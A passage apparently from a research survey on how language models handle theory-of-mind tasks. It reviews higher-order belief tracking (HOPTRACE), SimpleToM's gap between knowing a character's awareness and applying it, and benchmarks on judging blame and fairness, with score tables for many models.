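Everyone inside a pair of braces knows that the others there have seen the same thing. The arrow goes one way, so Carl knows what Ann saw, but she doesn't know what he saw. Record 3 therefore shows where Carl thinks Ann thinks the key is, but not where Ann thinks Carl thinks it is. SymbolicToM uses a plain list of witnesses, which can't express this difference. If the list included both Ann and Carl, the method would produce the wrong answer that Ann knows Carl saw the bag.

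The program then answers the question in steps:

1. For "Ann thinks", it searches back from the last record and stops at record 3, which changed Ann's own belief. The place is the bag.
2. For "Ann thinks Ben thinks", it starts again from the last record. Record 3 doesn't involve Ben, so it stops at record 2, the box.
3. For the full chain, it starts from the end once more. Neither record 3 nor record 2 covers all three people in the right way, so it stops at record 1 and answers "the drawer".

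It also prints the record it used at each step, so a person can check where an answer came from.

Starting each search from the end matters. Suppose that before the move to the box, Ann and Ben had moved the key from the drawer to a shelf, and Carl had secretly watched that too. A program that continued backward from the box to the last thing Carl saw would stop at the shelf. The right answer is still the drawer, because Ben doesn't know that Carl saw that move. Replacing the separate searches with one continued backward search lowered accuracy by 39.9 points, more than any other change the researchers tried. Replacing the one-way records with plain lists lowered it by 23.5 points.

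The table compares HOPTRACE with chain of thought and with the two belief-tracking methods described earlier, averaged over the same four models on the prose stories:

| Method | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 90.3% | 62.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| TimeToM | 72.5% | 67.5% | 45.8% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| RecToM | 74.5% | 64.8% | 49.0% | 45.0% | 41.3% |
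| HOPTRACE | 91.8% | 67.0% | 72.8% | 70.3% | 81.0% |

HOPTRACE has no advantage on second-order questions but a large one on third-order questions and above. With the models' built-in reasoning turned on, it raised fourth-order accuracy from 60.5% to 83.2%. It uses the same set of records for every question about a story, so it needed only about 4,200 tokens per story, compared with 86,000 for TimeToM and 165,000 for RecToM.

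In its original form, RecToM might do better on HOPTOM than this comparison suggests. It was nearly perfect on Hi-ToM in Lei and colleagues' own tests, but scored only 61% to 80% when You and colleagues ran it on that benchmark with other models and adapted prompts. HOPTRACE scored 82% to 88% on Hi-ToM. The contradictory answer key may account for part of RecToM's drop, but it can't account for all of it, since a consistent method could still reach 88.5%.

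HOPTRACE's remaining errors come mostly from the records. When the researchers supplied correct records for 90 questions, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 100%. The perfect score was partly guaranteed, because the researchers had checked the right answers against the same records and rules, but the improvement shows that the errors arise when the model reads the story. Qwen often left out who was watching whom, and it gained much less from HOPTRACE than Gemma did.

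Some models could handle the nesting. When given the records and asked to apply the search rules themselves, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well as the program, but Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell to 34% and 29%.

Both the program and the definition of effective order apply only when beliefs are definite and events clearly settle them. They don't cover degrees of confidence, partial trust or beliefs inferred from indirect signs. Suppose Carl comes back into the room and sees Ann glance at her bag. He may suspect that the key is in it, and she may wonder whether he suspects. A reader can follow this easily, but no single event settles what either of them believes, so the question of what Ann thinks Carl thinks has no clear effective order.

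## Judging whether behaviour was reasonable given what a character knew

People seldom work out what someone knows for its own sake. They usually want to predict what that person will do, or to decide whether they acted sensibly. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested whether language models can put such knowledge to use. In one of their stories, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model then answers three questions, each with two options:

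| Question | Right answer | What the reader has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? | No | The can is opaque, and shoppers don't open food before they pay |
| Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? | Pay | Mary doesn't know about the mould, and a shopper who thinks the crisps are fine will buy them |
| She paid. Was that reasonable? | Yes | Paying is a sensible thing to do for someone who doesn't know about the mould |

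The awareness question is explicit, and the other two are applied. The applied questions don't mention what Mary knows, so the reader has to realise that her knowledge matters and also work out what it is. For the judgement question, the reader also needs a standard for what counts as reasonable.

The gap between explicit and applied questions is a model's accuracy on awareness questions minus its accuracy on behaviour or judgement questions. A large gap would mean that a model can report what a character knows without using it. *BASIS* (2026), which tests models in interactive tasks, raises the same concern about benchmarks that only ask what a character believes.

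### Two-sentence stories about hidden facts

Four language models wrote 3,600 stories for the benchmark, based on ten kinds of situation in which someone lacks information. These include spoiled food in a shop, faults in second-hand goods, health products whose sellers don't disclose their limits, and opaque bags with unexpected contents. The first sentence of each story states a fact that a person doesn't know, and the second describes what that person does. The stories are meant to avoid words such as "notice" and "believe", which reveal what a character knows in other benchmarks.

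Three crowdworkers checked each story, all of whom had passed a qualifying test that 81 of 100 candidates failed. They judged whether the fact was unexpected, whether the character would probably miss it, and whether each of the two possible actions fitted only someone who knew the fact or only someone who didn't. Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 stories to which no worker objected, with 3,441 questions in total. The workers did not check the judgement question. Its official answer, that Mary's behaviour was reasonable, is based on the researchers' own reasoning and a small comparison with people.

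A more serious weakness is that the right answers are the same in every story. The character is always unaware, does what an unaware person would do, and acts reasonably. Gu and colleagues left out true-belief versions because a model could answer those correctly from the facts alone. That is true of a single story, but matched pairs like BigToM's avoid the problem. Without them, a model that always answers "no" scores 100% on awareness. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, scored 91.8% on awareness, while the 3B version scored 62.1%. The 1B model's high score seems to reflect a tendency to answer "no" more than skill.

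### Scores below chance

The version of the paper published in 2026 covers 21 models, including GPT-5. These are some of the results without any added help:

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
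| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-5's gap is 34 percentage points for behaviour and 58 for judgement. Its joint accuracy can't be higher than 40%. The two best models, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, both reason before they answer, but so do GPT-5 and o1. The full release of o1 did much worse than the preview, and raising its reasoning effort added less than two points to either applied score.

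On 1,147 two-option questions, a model that guessed would almost certainly score between 45% and 55%, so GPT-4o's 15.3% on judgement can't be the result of guessing. It called the behaviour unreasonable in about 970 stories, and reversing all its answers would give a score of 84.7%. GPT-5's 40.0% is also reliably below chance. Both models were following a wrong rule, as three-year-olds do when they say Sally will look in the box.

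The score doesn't show which rule a model is following. The model might call an action unreasonable whenever the story contains something bad, or it might simply prefer the answer "not reasonable". Stories in which the character knew about the problem and ignored it would help distinguish these possibilities, but SimpleToM has none.

Scores near 50% are also hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.6% on judgement, while the much larger Llama 3.1 405B scored 10.0%. But in a third of the stories, the 8B model predicted the wrong behaviour and still gave the right judgement, and in 17% it did the reverse. Its answers are inconsistent, so its higher score is not a sign of better understanding. GPT-4o scored 49.5% on behaviour, but it wasn't necessarily guessing, because its accuracy varied a lot between kinds of situation.

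### What reminders and written reasoning change

Gu and colleagues tried several ways of helping three strong models. The simplest was a reminder. They put the awareness question and the model's own answer to it into the prompt, then asked the applied question. They also tried chain of thought, with either a general instruction to think step by step or an additional instruction to "think carefully about what each person is aware or not aware of". These are the judgement scores:

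| Help in the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 10.0% | 24.9% |
| General advice to consider mental states | 14.9% | 9.9% | 27.1% |
| Chain of thought | 39.2% | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| Reminder of the model's own answer | 42.2% | 25.8% | 84.1% |
| Chain of thought about awareness | 86.7% | 79.9% | 77.8% |
| Reminder and chain of thought about awareness | 94.7% | 90.7% | 96.5% |

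Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgement score rose from 24.9% to 84.1% when the model was reminded of something it had already worked out. Ordinary chain of thought raised the score only to 39.4%. Writing out more reasoning evidently doesn't help much if it never addresses what the character knows. The reminder helped the other two models less, and it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 54.6% to 27.2%.

The reminder raised all three strong models' scores on behaviour: GPT-4o went from 49.5% to 82.8%, Llama 3.1 405B from 58.2% to 89.5%, and Claude from 67.0% to 96.9%.

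All three models scored above 90% on both applied questions when they were given the reminder and the awareness instruction together. Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that the stories are sound. The scores also show that, as with SimToM, the models could do each step once the researchers had supplied part of the reasoning.

A reminder contains both a question and an answer, and Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-ToM*, tested them separately. They studied Jev, a model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text, on 200 of SimpleToM's behaviour questions:

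| Added to the prompt | Jev's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.0% |
| The awareness question, with no answer | 80.5% |
| The question and Jev's own answer | 88.5% |
| The question and the opposite answer | 75.5% |

Adding the question alone produced two thirds of the improvement. Jev did better even with the opposite answer than with no reminder, although that answer usually stated that the character knew the hidden fact. A reminder can therefore work largely by raising the subject of awareness, with the model making little use of the answer. This result comes from one unusual model. On a combined set of SimpleToM and BigToM questions, three of the four other decision models in the study did worse with their own answers in the prompt than with nothing added.

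### The snake in the toolbox

One reasoning error involves a story in which Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a heavy toolbox, with a venomous snake hidden inside, towards the community garden. The question is whether the neighbour will offer to help or will keep a safe distance and alert animal control.

GPT-4o chose animal control, both with and without chain of thought. Its written reasoning correctly notes that the snake is in the toolbox and that the neighbour sees Emily carrying the toolbox. It then concludes that the neighbour will be concerned about safety because the toolbox contains a dangerous snake, but doesn't explain how the neighbour could know this. In another case of the curse of knowledge, a few lines later it describes the neighbour as "knowing or suspecting" that the snake is there, which nothing in the story supports.

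GPT-4o also makes a mistake when it rejects the offer of help because the neighbour might get bitten. That risk is a good reason for the neighbour not to carry the box, but it has no bearing on whether they will offer to.

When Gu and colleagues asked directly whether the neighbour was aware of the snake, GPT-4o answered correctly. When told to think about awareness, it wrote that the neighbour did not know about the snake and chose the offer of help as its answer. A model's written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how it reached its answer, but here the answer changed as soon as the reasoning included what the neighbour didn't know.

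### Why models call Mary's behaviour unreasonable

Gu and colleagues conclude that models can infer what a character knows but often fail to apply it. The results on behaviour support this well, because the question "What will Mary do next?" is hard to misread, models usually answer correctly that she is unaware, and a reminder removes most of their errors.

*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides theory of mind tasks into two steps: deciding whether and how deeply to reason about someone's mind, and then making the right inference. This distinction helps describe the failure in the snake story, where GPT-4o could make the inference but didn't attempt it until instructed to.

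The judgement question is also difficult because "reasonable" has two readings. It can mean sensible given what the person knew and could be expected to find out, or it can mean the right thing to do given all the facts, including those the person could not have known. Someone who boards a train that later breaks down has acted reasonably in the first sense, even though the bus would have been the better choice. Likewise, Mary's purchase of the crisps is reasonable in the first sense but not in the second.

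A model that consistently judged by all the facts would score 100% on awareness and behaviour and 0% on judgement. No model fits this pattern exactly, but some come close to 0% on judgement. Claude 3 Opus scored 98.3% on awareness, 64.4% on behaviour and 9.6% on judgement. Judging by all the facts could explain many of its errors on judgement, but not its errors on behaviour.

The wording of the question may encourage models to judge Mary as if she knew about the mould. SimpleToM uses the words "and not" to contrast paying for the crisps, which Mary did, with reporting the mould, then asks the model to describe her behaviour. This makes reporting the mould sound like an option she passed up, which would make sense only if she knew about it.

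Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three models, and no score rose above 30%. In one version they asked whether Mary's choice was "wrong", which has the same two readings as "reasonable". In others they offered a word such as "irresponsible" as the alternative to "reasonable". The all-facts reading makes low scores on those versions harder to explain, because "irresponsible" hardly describes someone who couldn't have known. But in none of the wordings they list do they ask whether paying was reasonable *given what Mary knew*, which would be the most direct test.

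The reminder results suggest that the low judgement scores aren't due only to a failure to apply the belief. With the reminder, Llama 3.1 405B predicted behaviour correctly 89.5% of the time, so it apparently took the character's ignorance into account. Yet it judged the same behaviour reasonable only 25.8% of the time. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* reports a similar split in Llama 3.1 8B. Including one behaviour question with its answer in the prompt raised the model's behaviour score from 28.9% to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%.

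An error by Claude 3.5 Sonnet supports the same conclusion. William has an infected spider bite on his stomach, hidden under his clothes. A coworker invites him to a beach volleyball tournament and expects him to accept enthusiastically. Claude was instructed to think about awareness, and it did consider that the coworker might not know about the bite. But it still called the behaviour unreasonable "regardless of awareness", reasoning that the coworker should have allowed for William having reasons to decline. The error came more from a strict standard of conduct than from a failure to think about what the coworker knew. Claude changed its answer when the prompt also included a reminder that it had judged the coworker to be unaware.

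People seem to read the question as the researchers intended, judging characters by what they knew. Gu and colleagues collected one human answer to each of 150 questions about 50 stories, five stories from each kind of situation. Human accuracy stayed high across all three question types and fell much less than the models' did. With only 50 answers per question type, the comparison is rough. It also can't show whether a model that answers differently has lost track of what Mary knew or is applying a different standard, which would matter a great deal in deciding whether to blame her.

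Caution learned in safety training is another possible cause. Developers train models to avoid helping with harmful activities and to take dangers seriously, so a model might favour whichever option deals with the danger, such as calling animal control or reporting the mould.

Models predict behaviour best in stories about health, which suggests that caution doesn't cause most of their errors on behaviour, since these stories would then be among the hardest. In one, a sports therapist promotes a recovery cream to an athlete to earn a commission, knowing that it contains a banned substance. Models tend to predict correctly that the athlete will buy the product. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training may help by making models more alert to sensitive topics. The story also includes the therapist's motive for hiding the problem, which may help by making it obvious that the athlete doesn't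 know. Models still did poorly on the judgement questions for these stories, often calling the purchase unreasonable after predicting it.

Some of the strongest models had somewhat higher, though still low, judgement scores for stories about opaque containers. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the stories' resemblance to the Smarties test, which may appear in the models' training text. If so, familiarity would explain some of the variation between situations, with no need to assume caution.

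The benchmark has the data for a better test of caution. The models that wrote the stories produced milder and more severe versions of each hidden fact, and Gu and colleagues published ratings of how harmful each story is. If caution matters, accuracy should fall as the harm increases, so models should make more errors when the hidden fact is a snake in a toolbox than when it is yoghurt in a KFC bag. Gu and colleagues left this test to later research.

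On present evidence, the best explanation for the errors on behaviour is that the models don't consider what the character knows. The errors on judgement probably have a second cause. The models may be applying a different standard of reasonableness, which fits the results better than caution does.

### Models newer than GPT-5

As of early December 2026, no published SimpleToM results appear to give separate scores for awareness, behaviour and judgement for any model newer than GPT-5, so it is unknown whether the strongest current models still show the gap.

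Chung and colleagues tested two newer models on 891 of the benchmark's questions, but they report only a combined score for each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 67.0% and GPT-5.6-Luna, at low reasoning effort, got 49.7%. If the three types of question were equally common, a model could average 50% by getting every awareness question right and about 25% of each applied type, but many other combinations would give the same average.

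GPT-5 averaged 67.7% in Gu and colleagues' study. Comparing this score with those in Chung and colleagues' study is risky, because the same version of GPT-3.5 averaged 24.4% in Gu's study and 55.2% in Chung's.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* gives separate scores for awareness, behaviour and judgement, but only for three small open models, none of them newer than GPT-5. GPT-oss-20B had the most striking scores, with 100% on awareness, 69.6% on behaviour and 3.1% on judgement. A reminder raised its judgement score to 17.6%. Showing it an answered question about a different kind of situation raised the score to 42.2%, its best result but still below chance.

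The other two models also appear in Gu and colleagues' study, with very different judgement scores:

| Model | Gu and colleagues | *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.6% | 26.2% |

Gu and colleagues had the models write the letter of their answer, while the later study used different prompts and compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the text of each option. Between the two studies, Qwen's score went from far below chance to far above it, and Llama's went the other way. At least for small models, a single judgement score depends as much on the method of asking as on the model.

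## Judging whether blame or punishment is fair

Mary's mouldy crisps were a danger mainly to her, but when a mistake hurts someone else, people also have to decide whether to blame the person who made it. Blameworthiness is how much a person deserves blame, given what they did, knew and intended. A fairness judgement is a judgement of whether a character deserves the blame, anger or punishment they receive from others.

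Take the host with the nut cake. Call her Nora, and suppose she serves the cake to Omar, who is allergic to nuts. Depending on what she knew and wanted, any of these terms could apply:

| Term | Meaning | Nora and the cake |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | harm that a person neither intended nor had good reason to foresee | The baker wrongly assured her that the cake had no nuts |
| Negligence | failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken | She knew about the allergy but never read the ingredients |
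| Attempted harm | an action meant to cause harm that fails to do so | She ordered a nut cake to make Omar ill, but the baker left out the nuts |
| Excuse | a fact that reduces or removes blame without making the harm any less bad | The baker's false assurance, or a threat that forced her to serve the cake |

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, take five questions from psychological theories of blame. They ask whether the person acted deliberately, whether they acted freely, whether they knew or should have foreseen what would happen, whether they could have prevented it, and whether they had a duty to. Intention here applies to the action, while foreknowledge applies to its result. Nora serves the cake deliberately in every version, so her blame depends largely on what she knew or should have known. Yu and colleagues also separate responsibility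 from blame, because a person can be accountable for an event and still have an excuse that spares them moral criticism.

### Intention and outcome

Leaving negligence and threats aside, there are four cases:

| What Nora believes about the cake | Omar falls ill | Omar is fine |
|---|---|---|
| It has nuts and will make him ill, as she wants | deliberate harm | attempted harm |
| It has no nuts | accidental harm | no harm, intended or actual |

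Nora has a false belief in two of these cases, accidental harm and attempted harm, and these cases show whether a reader is thinking about her mind. Someone who judges only by the outcome will blame her for the accident and excuse the attempt, but will judge deliberate harm and harmless acts correctly. A test with only those last two cases would therefore not detect this shortcut, just as a test with only false-belief stories does not detect the rule "name the first location".

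Liane Young and colleagues used this design in a 2007 brain-imaging study. In one of their stories, Grace puts white powder in a friend's coffee. Different versions vary whether the powder is sugar or poison, and which of the two Grace believes it is. People condemned her for trying to poison her friend even when the powder was sugar. The right temporoparietal junction, a brain region involved in thinking about beliefs, responded most strongly to these stories of attempted harm.

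In 2008 Fiery Cushman found that people judged whether an action was wrong mainly by what the person acting believed and wanted. When they judged blame and punishment, they also considered whether that person had caused harm. The same reader can therefore answer "Did Nora do wrong?" and "How much should she be punished?" differently, so a test of one judgement shouldn't use the answer key for the other.

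Suppose Nora's cake turns out to be harmless, but Omar falls ill from a restaurant meal he ate earlier. Cushman also found that people tend to blame someone like Nora *less* in this case than if Omar had stayed well, although her plan and her failure are the same. Cushman proposes that people use two processes to judge blame. They start from the harm and look for whoever caused it, and they also start from the action and examine the mental states behind it. On this account, people blame Nora less because the first process leads them to a different cause of Omar's illness.

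### When the person blaming is mistaken

Omar can be mistaken too. He might blame Nora because he believes she served the cake when her flatmate did, which is a false belief about an event. Or he might be right that Nora served it but wrong to think she knew about the nuts, which is a false belief about her belief. To explain his anger in the second case, a reader has to follow what Omar thinks Nora thought.

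The question "Is it fair that Omar is angry?" can mean either "Is his anger understandable, given what he knows?" or "Does Nora deserve punishment, given what she did and knew?", just as "reasonable" had two readings in Mary's story. If Omar is in hospital and has heard only that Nora chose the cake, his anger makes sense, but she still doesn't deserve punishment if the baker misled her.

Punishing someone also requires better evidence than being angry at them. *Who is responsible?* (2025), a study of how people blame robots and humans, describes blame as hard on both sides, so people usually need evidence before they blame. It also describes hindsight bias, which makes evidence look stronger than it is because people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. In Nora's case, this bias could make an honest accident look like negligence.

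Anger can also affect the verdict. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which anger made people blame and punish more severely in legal cases, though less so when they expected to have to justify their decision. When Tak and colleagues induced anger in Qwen3, a small reasoning model, it also gave more severe punishments.

A fair verdict sometimes depends on a second-order belief. Suppose Ann and Ben work in a shop with a cellar. Their manager announces that a step on the cellar stairs has broken, but Ben is wearing earphones and doesn't hear. An hour later, Ann sees Ben heading for the stairs and says nothing. He falls and breaks his wrist. In one version, Ben's hair hid the earphones and he happened to nod during the announcement, so Ann thinks he heard it. In the other, she noticed the earphones.

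| | Ann thinks Ben heard | Ann knows Ben didn't hear |
|---|---|---|
| Is the step broken? | yes | yes |
| Does Ann know? | yes | yes |
| Does Ben know? | no | no |
| Does Ann think Ben knows? | yes | no |
| Her silence | an honest mistake, or at worst careless | a failure to warn someone she knew was in danger |

Before the verdict, the two versions differ only in the fourth row. A reader who tracks only the step and what Ann and Ben each know about it has no reason to judge Ann differently in the two versions. Ben's anger is understandable in both, since he knows that Ann had heard about the step and let him walk past. But if he thinks she knew he hadn't heard, he is wrong in the first version. To see his mistake, the reader has to follow what Ben thinks Ann thinks Ben knows, which is a third-order belief.

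### Children who see the mistake and don't adjust the punishment

Children learn to recognise a mistaken belief before they reliably take it into account when they punish. In 2011 Melanie Killen and colleagues told children aged three to eight about a boy who is helping his teacher tidy up. He throws away a paper bag, not knowing that another child's cupcake is inside. Children who didn't understand his false belief were more likely to think he meant badly and to say he should get in trouble. Most five-year-olds understood it but still rated his intentions as neutral. Children didn't usually say that he meant well until they were seven or eight.

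That story covers only accidental harm, and the children had to assume that the boy meant well. Ochoa, Rodini and Moses (2022), in *False Belief Understanding and Moral Judgment in Young Children*, tested both good and bad intentions and stated them outright. In one of their stories, which is simple enough for a four-year-old to follow, Bobby finds a kitten in a bucket and a skunk in a bin. He says that he wants to make Jacob happy by giving him the kitten, or to upset him by giving him the skunk. The animals then swap places. If Bobby doesn't see the swap, a kind Bobby gives Jacob the skunk, which is accidental harm, and an unkind Bobby gives him the kitten, which is attempted harm.

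The children said what Bobby thought was in the container and what was really in it. They also said whether he was being mean, nice or just okay, and whether he should get a time-out, a treat or nothing. In the first study, of 64 children, five-year-olds who better understood Bobby's false belief rated him as nicer when he meant well, even though Jacob got the skunk. Four-year-olds with the same understanding generally did not. When Bobby had a false belief, neither age group clearly adjusted rewards and punishments to what he had intended.

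Ochoa and colleagues then simplified the task for a second study of 109 children and 42 adults. This time, four-year-olds who understood the false belief judged Bobby's intentions appropriately, but all the children still had trouble with punishment and reward. Adults referred to a mental state in 88% of their explanations, while children did so in 39%, however well they understood false beliefs.

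The children's difficulty resembles the gap in SimpleToM, where models report that Mary is unaware of the mould but then judge her as if she knew. A 2013 study by Cushman and others suggests another explanation. It found that, among children aged four to eight, intention began to affect judgements of wrongness at about five, but judgements of punishment only between six and eight. According to Ochoa and colleagues, Cushman's team attribute this to changes in how children connect intention, wrongness and punishment rather than to changes in theory of mind. A child or model that gives an undeserved punishment may therefore have correctly identified what the character believed.

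### CoMMET: Mia and the muddy table

Psychologists also use a longer test for children, the theory-of-mind booklet, which consists of illustrated stories with questions along the way. The questions start with simple desires and beliefs and go on to sarcasm, second-order beliefs and whether a character deserves blame. Hilary Richardson and colleagues used the booklet in a 2018 study of brain development between ages three and twelve.

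*CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) turned the booklet into a benchmark for language models. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote new stories, each time using one of 39 booklet stories as an example, and three people checked and corrected the results. The finished benchmark has 591 stories and 1,976 questions. The model needs only the text for 399 of the stories, and the rest also require pictures.

A model reads part of a story, answers a question in its own words and usually gets feedback before the next part. The scores are joint accuracy, meaning a story counts as correct only if every answer is right, so feedback can't make up for an earlier mistake. It can still help a model that has made no mistakes so far, because some of it repeats what a character believes just before a question that depends on that belief.

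In one story, Dad asks Mia to wipe the dining table, and she cleans it until it shines. While she is in the kitchen getting a drink of water, her brother Tom climbs on the table in muddy shoes and runs away. Mia and Dad come back into the room. Dad sees the big muddy footprints and gets angry with Mia for making a mess. The model then has to answer three questions and explain each answer:

| Question | Expected answer |
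|---|---|
| Is it fair that Dad is mad at Mia? | No, because it isn't her fault that Tom made the table dirty |
| Is Dad mad at Tom? | No, because he doesn't know that Tom climbed on the table |
| Is Mia mad at Tom? | No, because she didn't see who made the mess |

Surprisingly, the fairness question requires the least theory of mind. Mia didn't make the mess, so a model can answer correctly without considering what anyone believes. The other two questions test knowledge access in an applied way, because the reader has to predict someone's anger from what that person saw. A harder fairness question would need a story in which Mia did dirty the table but couldn't have known, for instance because Tom had put wet paint on the bottom of her water glass.

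Dad's conduct is also open to judgement. He had asked Mia to clean the table, so his suspicion is understandable, but he got angry without asking her what had happened. A model could reasonably say that his anger makes sense from his point of view and that Mia doesn't deserve it. Whether that answer gets the point depends on how the grader interprets "fair".

Mia's story belongs to a category called "Moral Reasoning, Belief, and Knowledge". These are the scores on the stories in it that need no pictures:

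| | Text only | Text with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.2% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.1% | 67.9% |
| People | 66.7% | 77.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.7% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.8% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.4% | 11.9% |

The category mixes several abilities, so these scores don't measure fairness judgements specifically. Another story in the category has seven questions, none about fairness. Leo steals a gold sticker that Mia has won and tells their teacher that the wind may have blown it out of the window. The teacher believes him and tells Mia the same thing. Both statements are false, but only Leo is lying. Leo later puts the sticker back, and the wind then does blow it away. The last question is whether he was lying earlier, and the correct answer is yes. The difference between a lie and an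 honest mistake matters a great deal for blame, but a model can answer all seven questions correctly without judging what anyone deserves.

Scoring whole stories also makes it hard to tell what went wrong. If GPT-5.4's errors were unrelated, a score of 69% would mean it answered about 88% of the questions correctly in three-question stories, or about 95% in seven-question ones. Llama 4 Maverick probably understands something about other minds despite its score of 2.4%, since it scored 74.3% on the stories about belief. It may repeatedly fail one kind of question, but the combined score can't show which.

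The human score is a weak baseline. There were eight unpaid volunteers, and only four read these stories without pictures. Their score of 66.7% would match 16 correct stories out of 24, which is compatible with a true rate of about 47% to 82%. Some volunteers also lost points because they wrote too little. For example, in a different category, one explained that a boy wanted to show his drawing but didn't mention that it was in the yellow folder. GPT-5.4 therefore did about as well as these volunteers, and Claude Opus 4.7 did better, at least at giving complete written answers.

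Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers. It agreed with the human reviewers on 73 of 89 explanations on which the three candidate graders disagreed, compared with 49 for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Claude Opus 4.7. The three graders agreed on about 97% of all the answers in that check, so grading errors probably don't explain the large gaps between models, though they could matter for smaller ones.

CoMMET's second-order stories form a separate category, which was the hardest for five of the seven models. In one story, a boy asks his mother for a race car and then for a robot instead, but she doesn't hear him change his mind. The race cars have sold out, so she buys him a robot and apologises that the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. He thinks she means the robot, so he is surprised to find one in the bag. Models often explained his surprise incorrectly because they assumed he knew she hadn't heard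 him. With text alone, Claude Opus 4.7 got 57.1% of the stories in this category right and GPT-5.4 got 47.6%. A model that makes this mistake would probably also struggle to judge Ann's silence at the cellar stairs.

### Accidents, attempts and orders

Some newer tests come closer to the four cases of intention and outcome. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *CogToM*, based one of their 46 tasks on the scenarios from Young's 2007 study. In their example, a doctor asks Xiao Wang to add a "supplementary fluid" to a patient's infusion bottle. The answer options include these situations:

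| The fluid | What its label says | What happens to the patient | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| too much insulin | fatal overdose | severe low blood sugar | deliberate harm |
| too much insulin | regular supplement | severe low blood sugar | accidental harm |
| saline | fatal overdose | stable | attempted harm |
| saline | regular supplement | stable | no harm, intended or actual |

One question asks when Xiao Wang's intention and the outcome differ in harmfulness. The right answer is attempted harm, since the accident isn't among the options. The other asks when the two match, and the answer is deliberate harm. Answering requires a model to separate what he meant from what happened, but not to judge how much blame he deserves.

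The task has 186 questions. Pairs of trained graduate students gave the same answer 92.9% of the time. But Tong and colleagues list it among the new tasks on which models did markedly worse than on others of the same type. The 22 models included some from 2023, so poor average results don't show how the best current models would do. The researchers also told the models not to explain their answers. Over all the tasks, the strongest models, such as GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80%.

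The answer key assumes that Xiao Wang wants to harm the patient if he reads "fatal overdose" and adds the fluid anyway. This is debatable, because a doctor asked him to add it and he may have trusted that the doctor had a reason. He would still deserve blame for not checking, though much less than a poisoner. Both questions also include an option in which he doesn't hear the doctor at all. The key counts this as neither a mismatch nor a match between intention and outcome, although doing nothing and intending nothing might seem to match.

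In a related CogToM task, two people contribute to the same harm. Nick finds James's painting while cleaning an exhibition room, thinks it is rubbish and throws it away. Ella knows whose painting it is but keeps quiet because she doesn't want it to be more popular than hers. If James blames only Nick, he overlooks Ella, who deserves most of the blame. However, the questions are about each person's intention, not who is to blame.

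Yu and colleagues ask the model directly about blame. In one of their stories, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader knows but orders the strike on that building anyway. The soldier who carries out the order also knows, and the strike injures the workers. The model rates the responsibility and blame of all three as none, low, medium or high.

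Ignorance excuses the general, and acting under orders may partly excuse the soldier, but the platoon leader has neither excuse. A model that judged by rank alone would blame the general most, while one that considered only who caused the injury most directly would blame the soldier.

The benchmark has 7,639 questions, some based on classic scenarios like this one and others on Reddit posts in which users describe real conflicts. Yu and colleagues tested 32 models and found that the models' judgements partly matched human judgements, with larger models matching more closely.

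*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) tested whether models distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect. GPT-4 and Claude 2 rated ten scenarios. Both rated an action as less permissible, and the harm as more intended, when the harm was the means to a goal, and also when it was avoidable. Each model was treated as a group of simulated participants, with 20 answers per prompt from GPT-4 but only five from Claude 2.

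Judgements of intention can depend on the outcome. People tend to say that someone caused a bad side effect intentionally but a good one unintentionally, even if the person cared equally little about both. Psychologists call this the Knobe effect. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested for it with 80 scenarios, half with good side effects and half with bad ones. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing but not caring that it will kill babies. Small Llama, Mistral and Gemma models rated from 0 to 10 how intentional each side effect was. Before fine-tuning, their ratings for good and bad effects largely overlapped, but the fine-tuned versions of all three rated bad effects as more intentional.

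These models could therefore count a bad outcome against a character twice, once as harm and again as apparent evidence of intention. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) suggests that people may want to hold models to a more objective standard than they apply to each other, so that a bad outcome doesn't distort a model's judgement of what someone intended. Under that standard, a model could score lower for giving the same answer as most people.

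### Where people disagree

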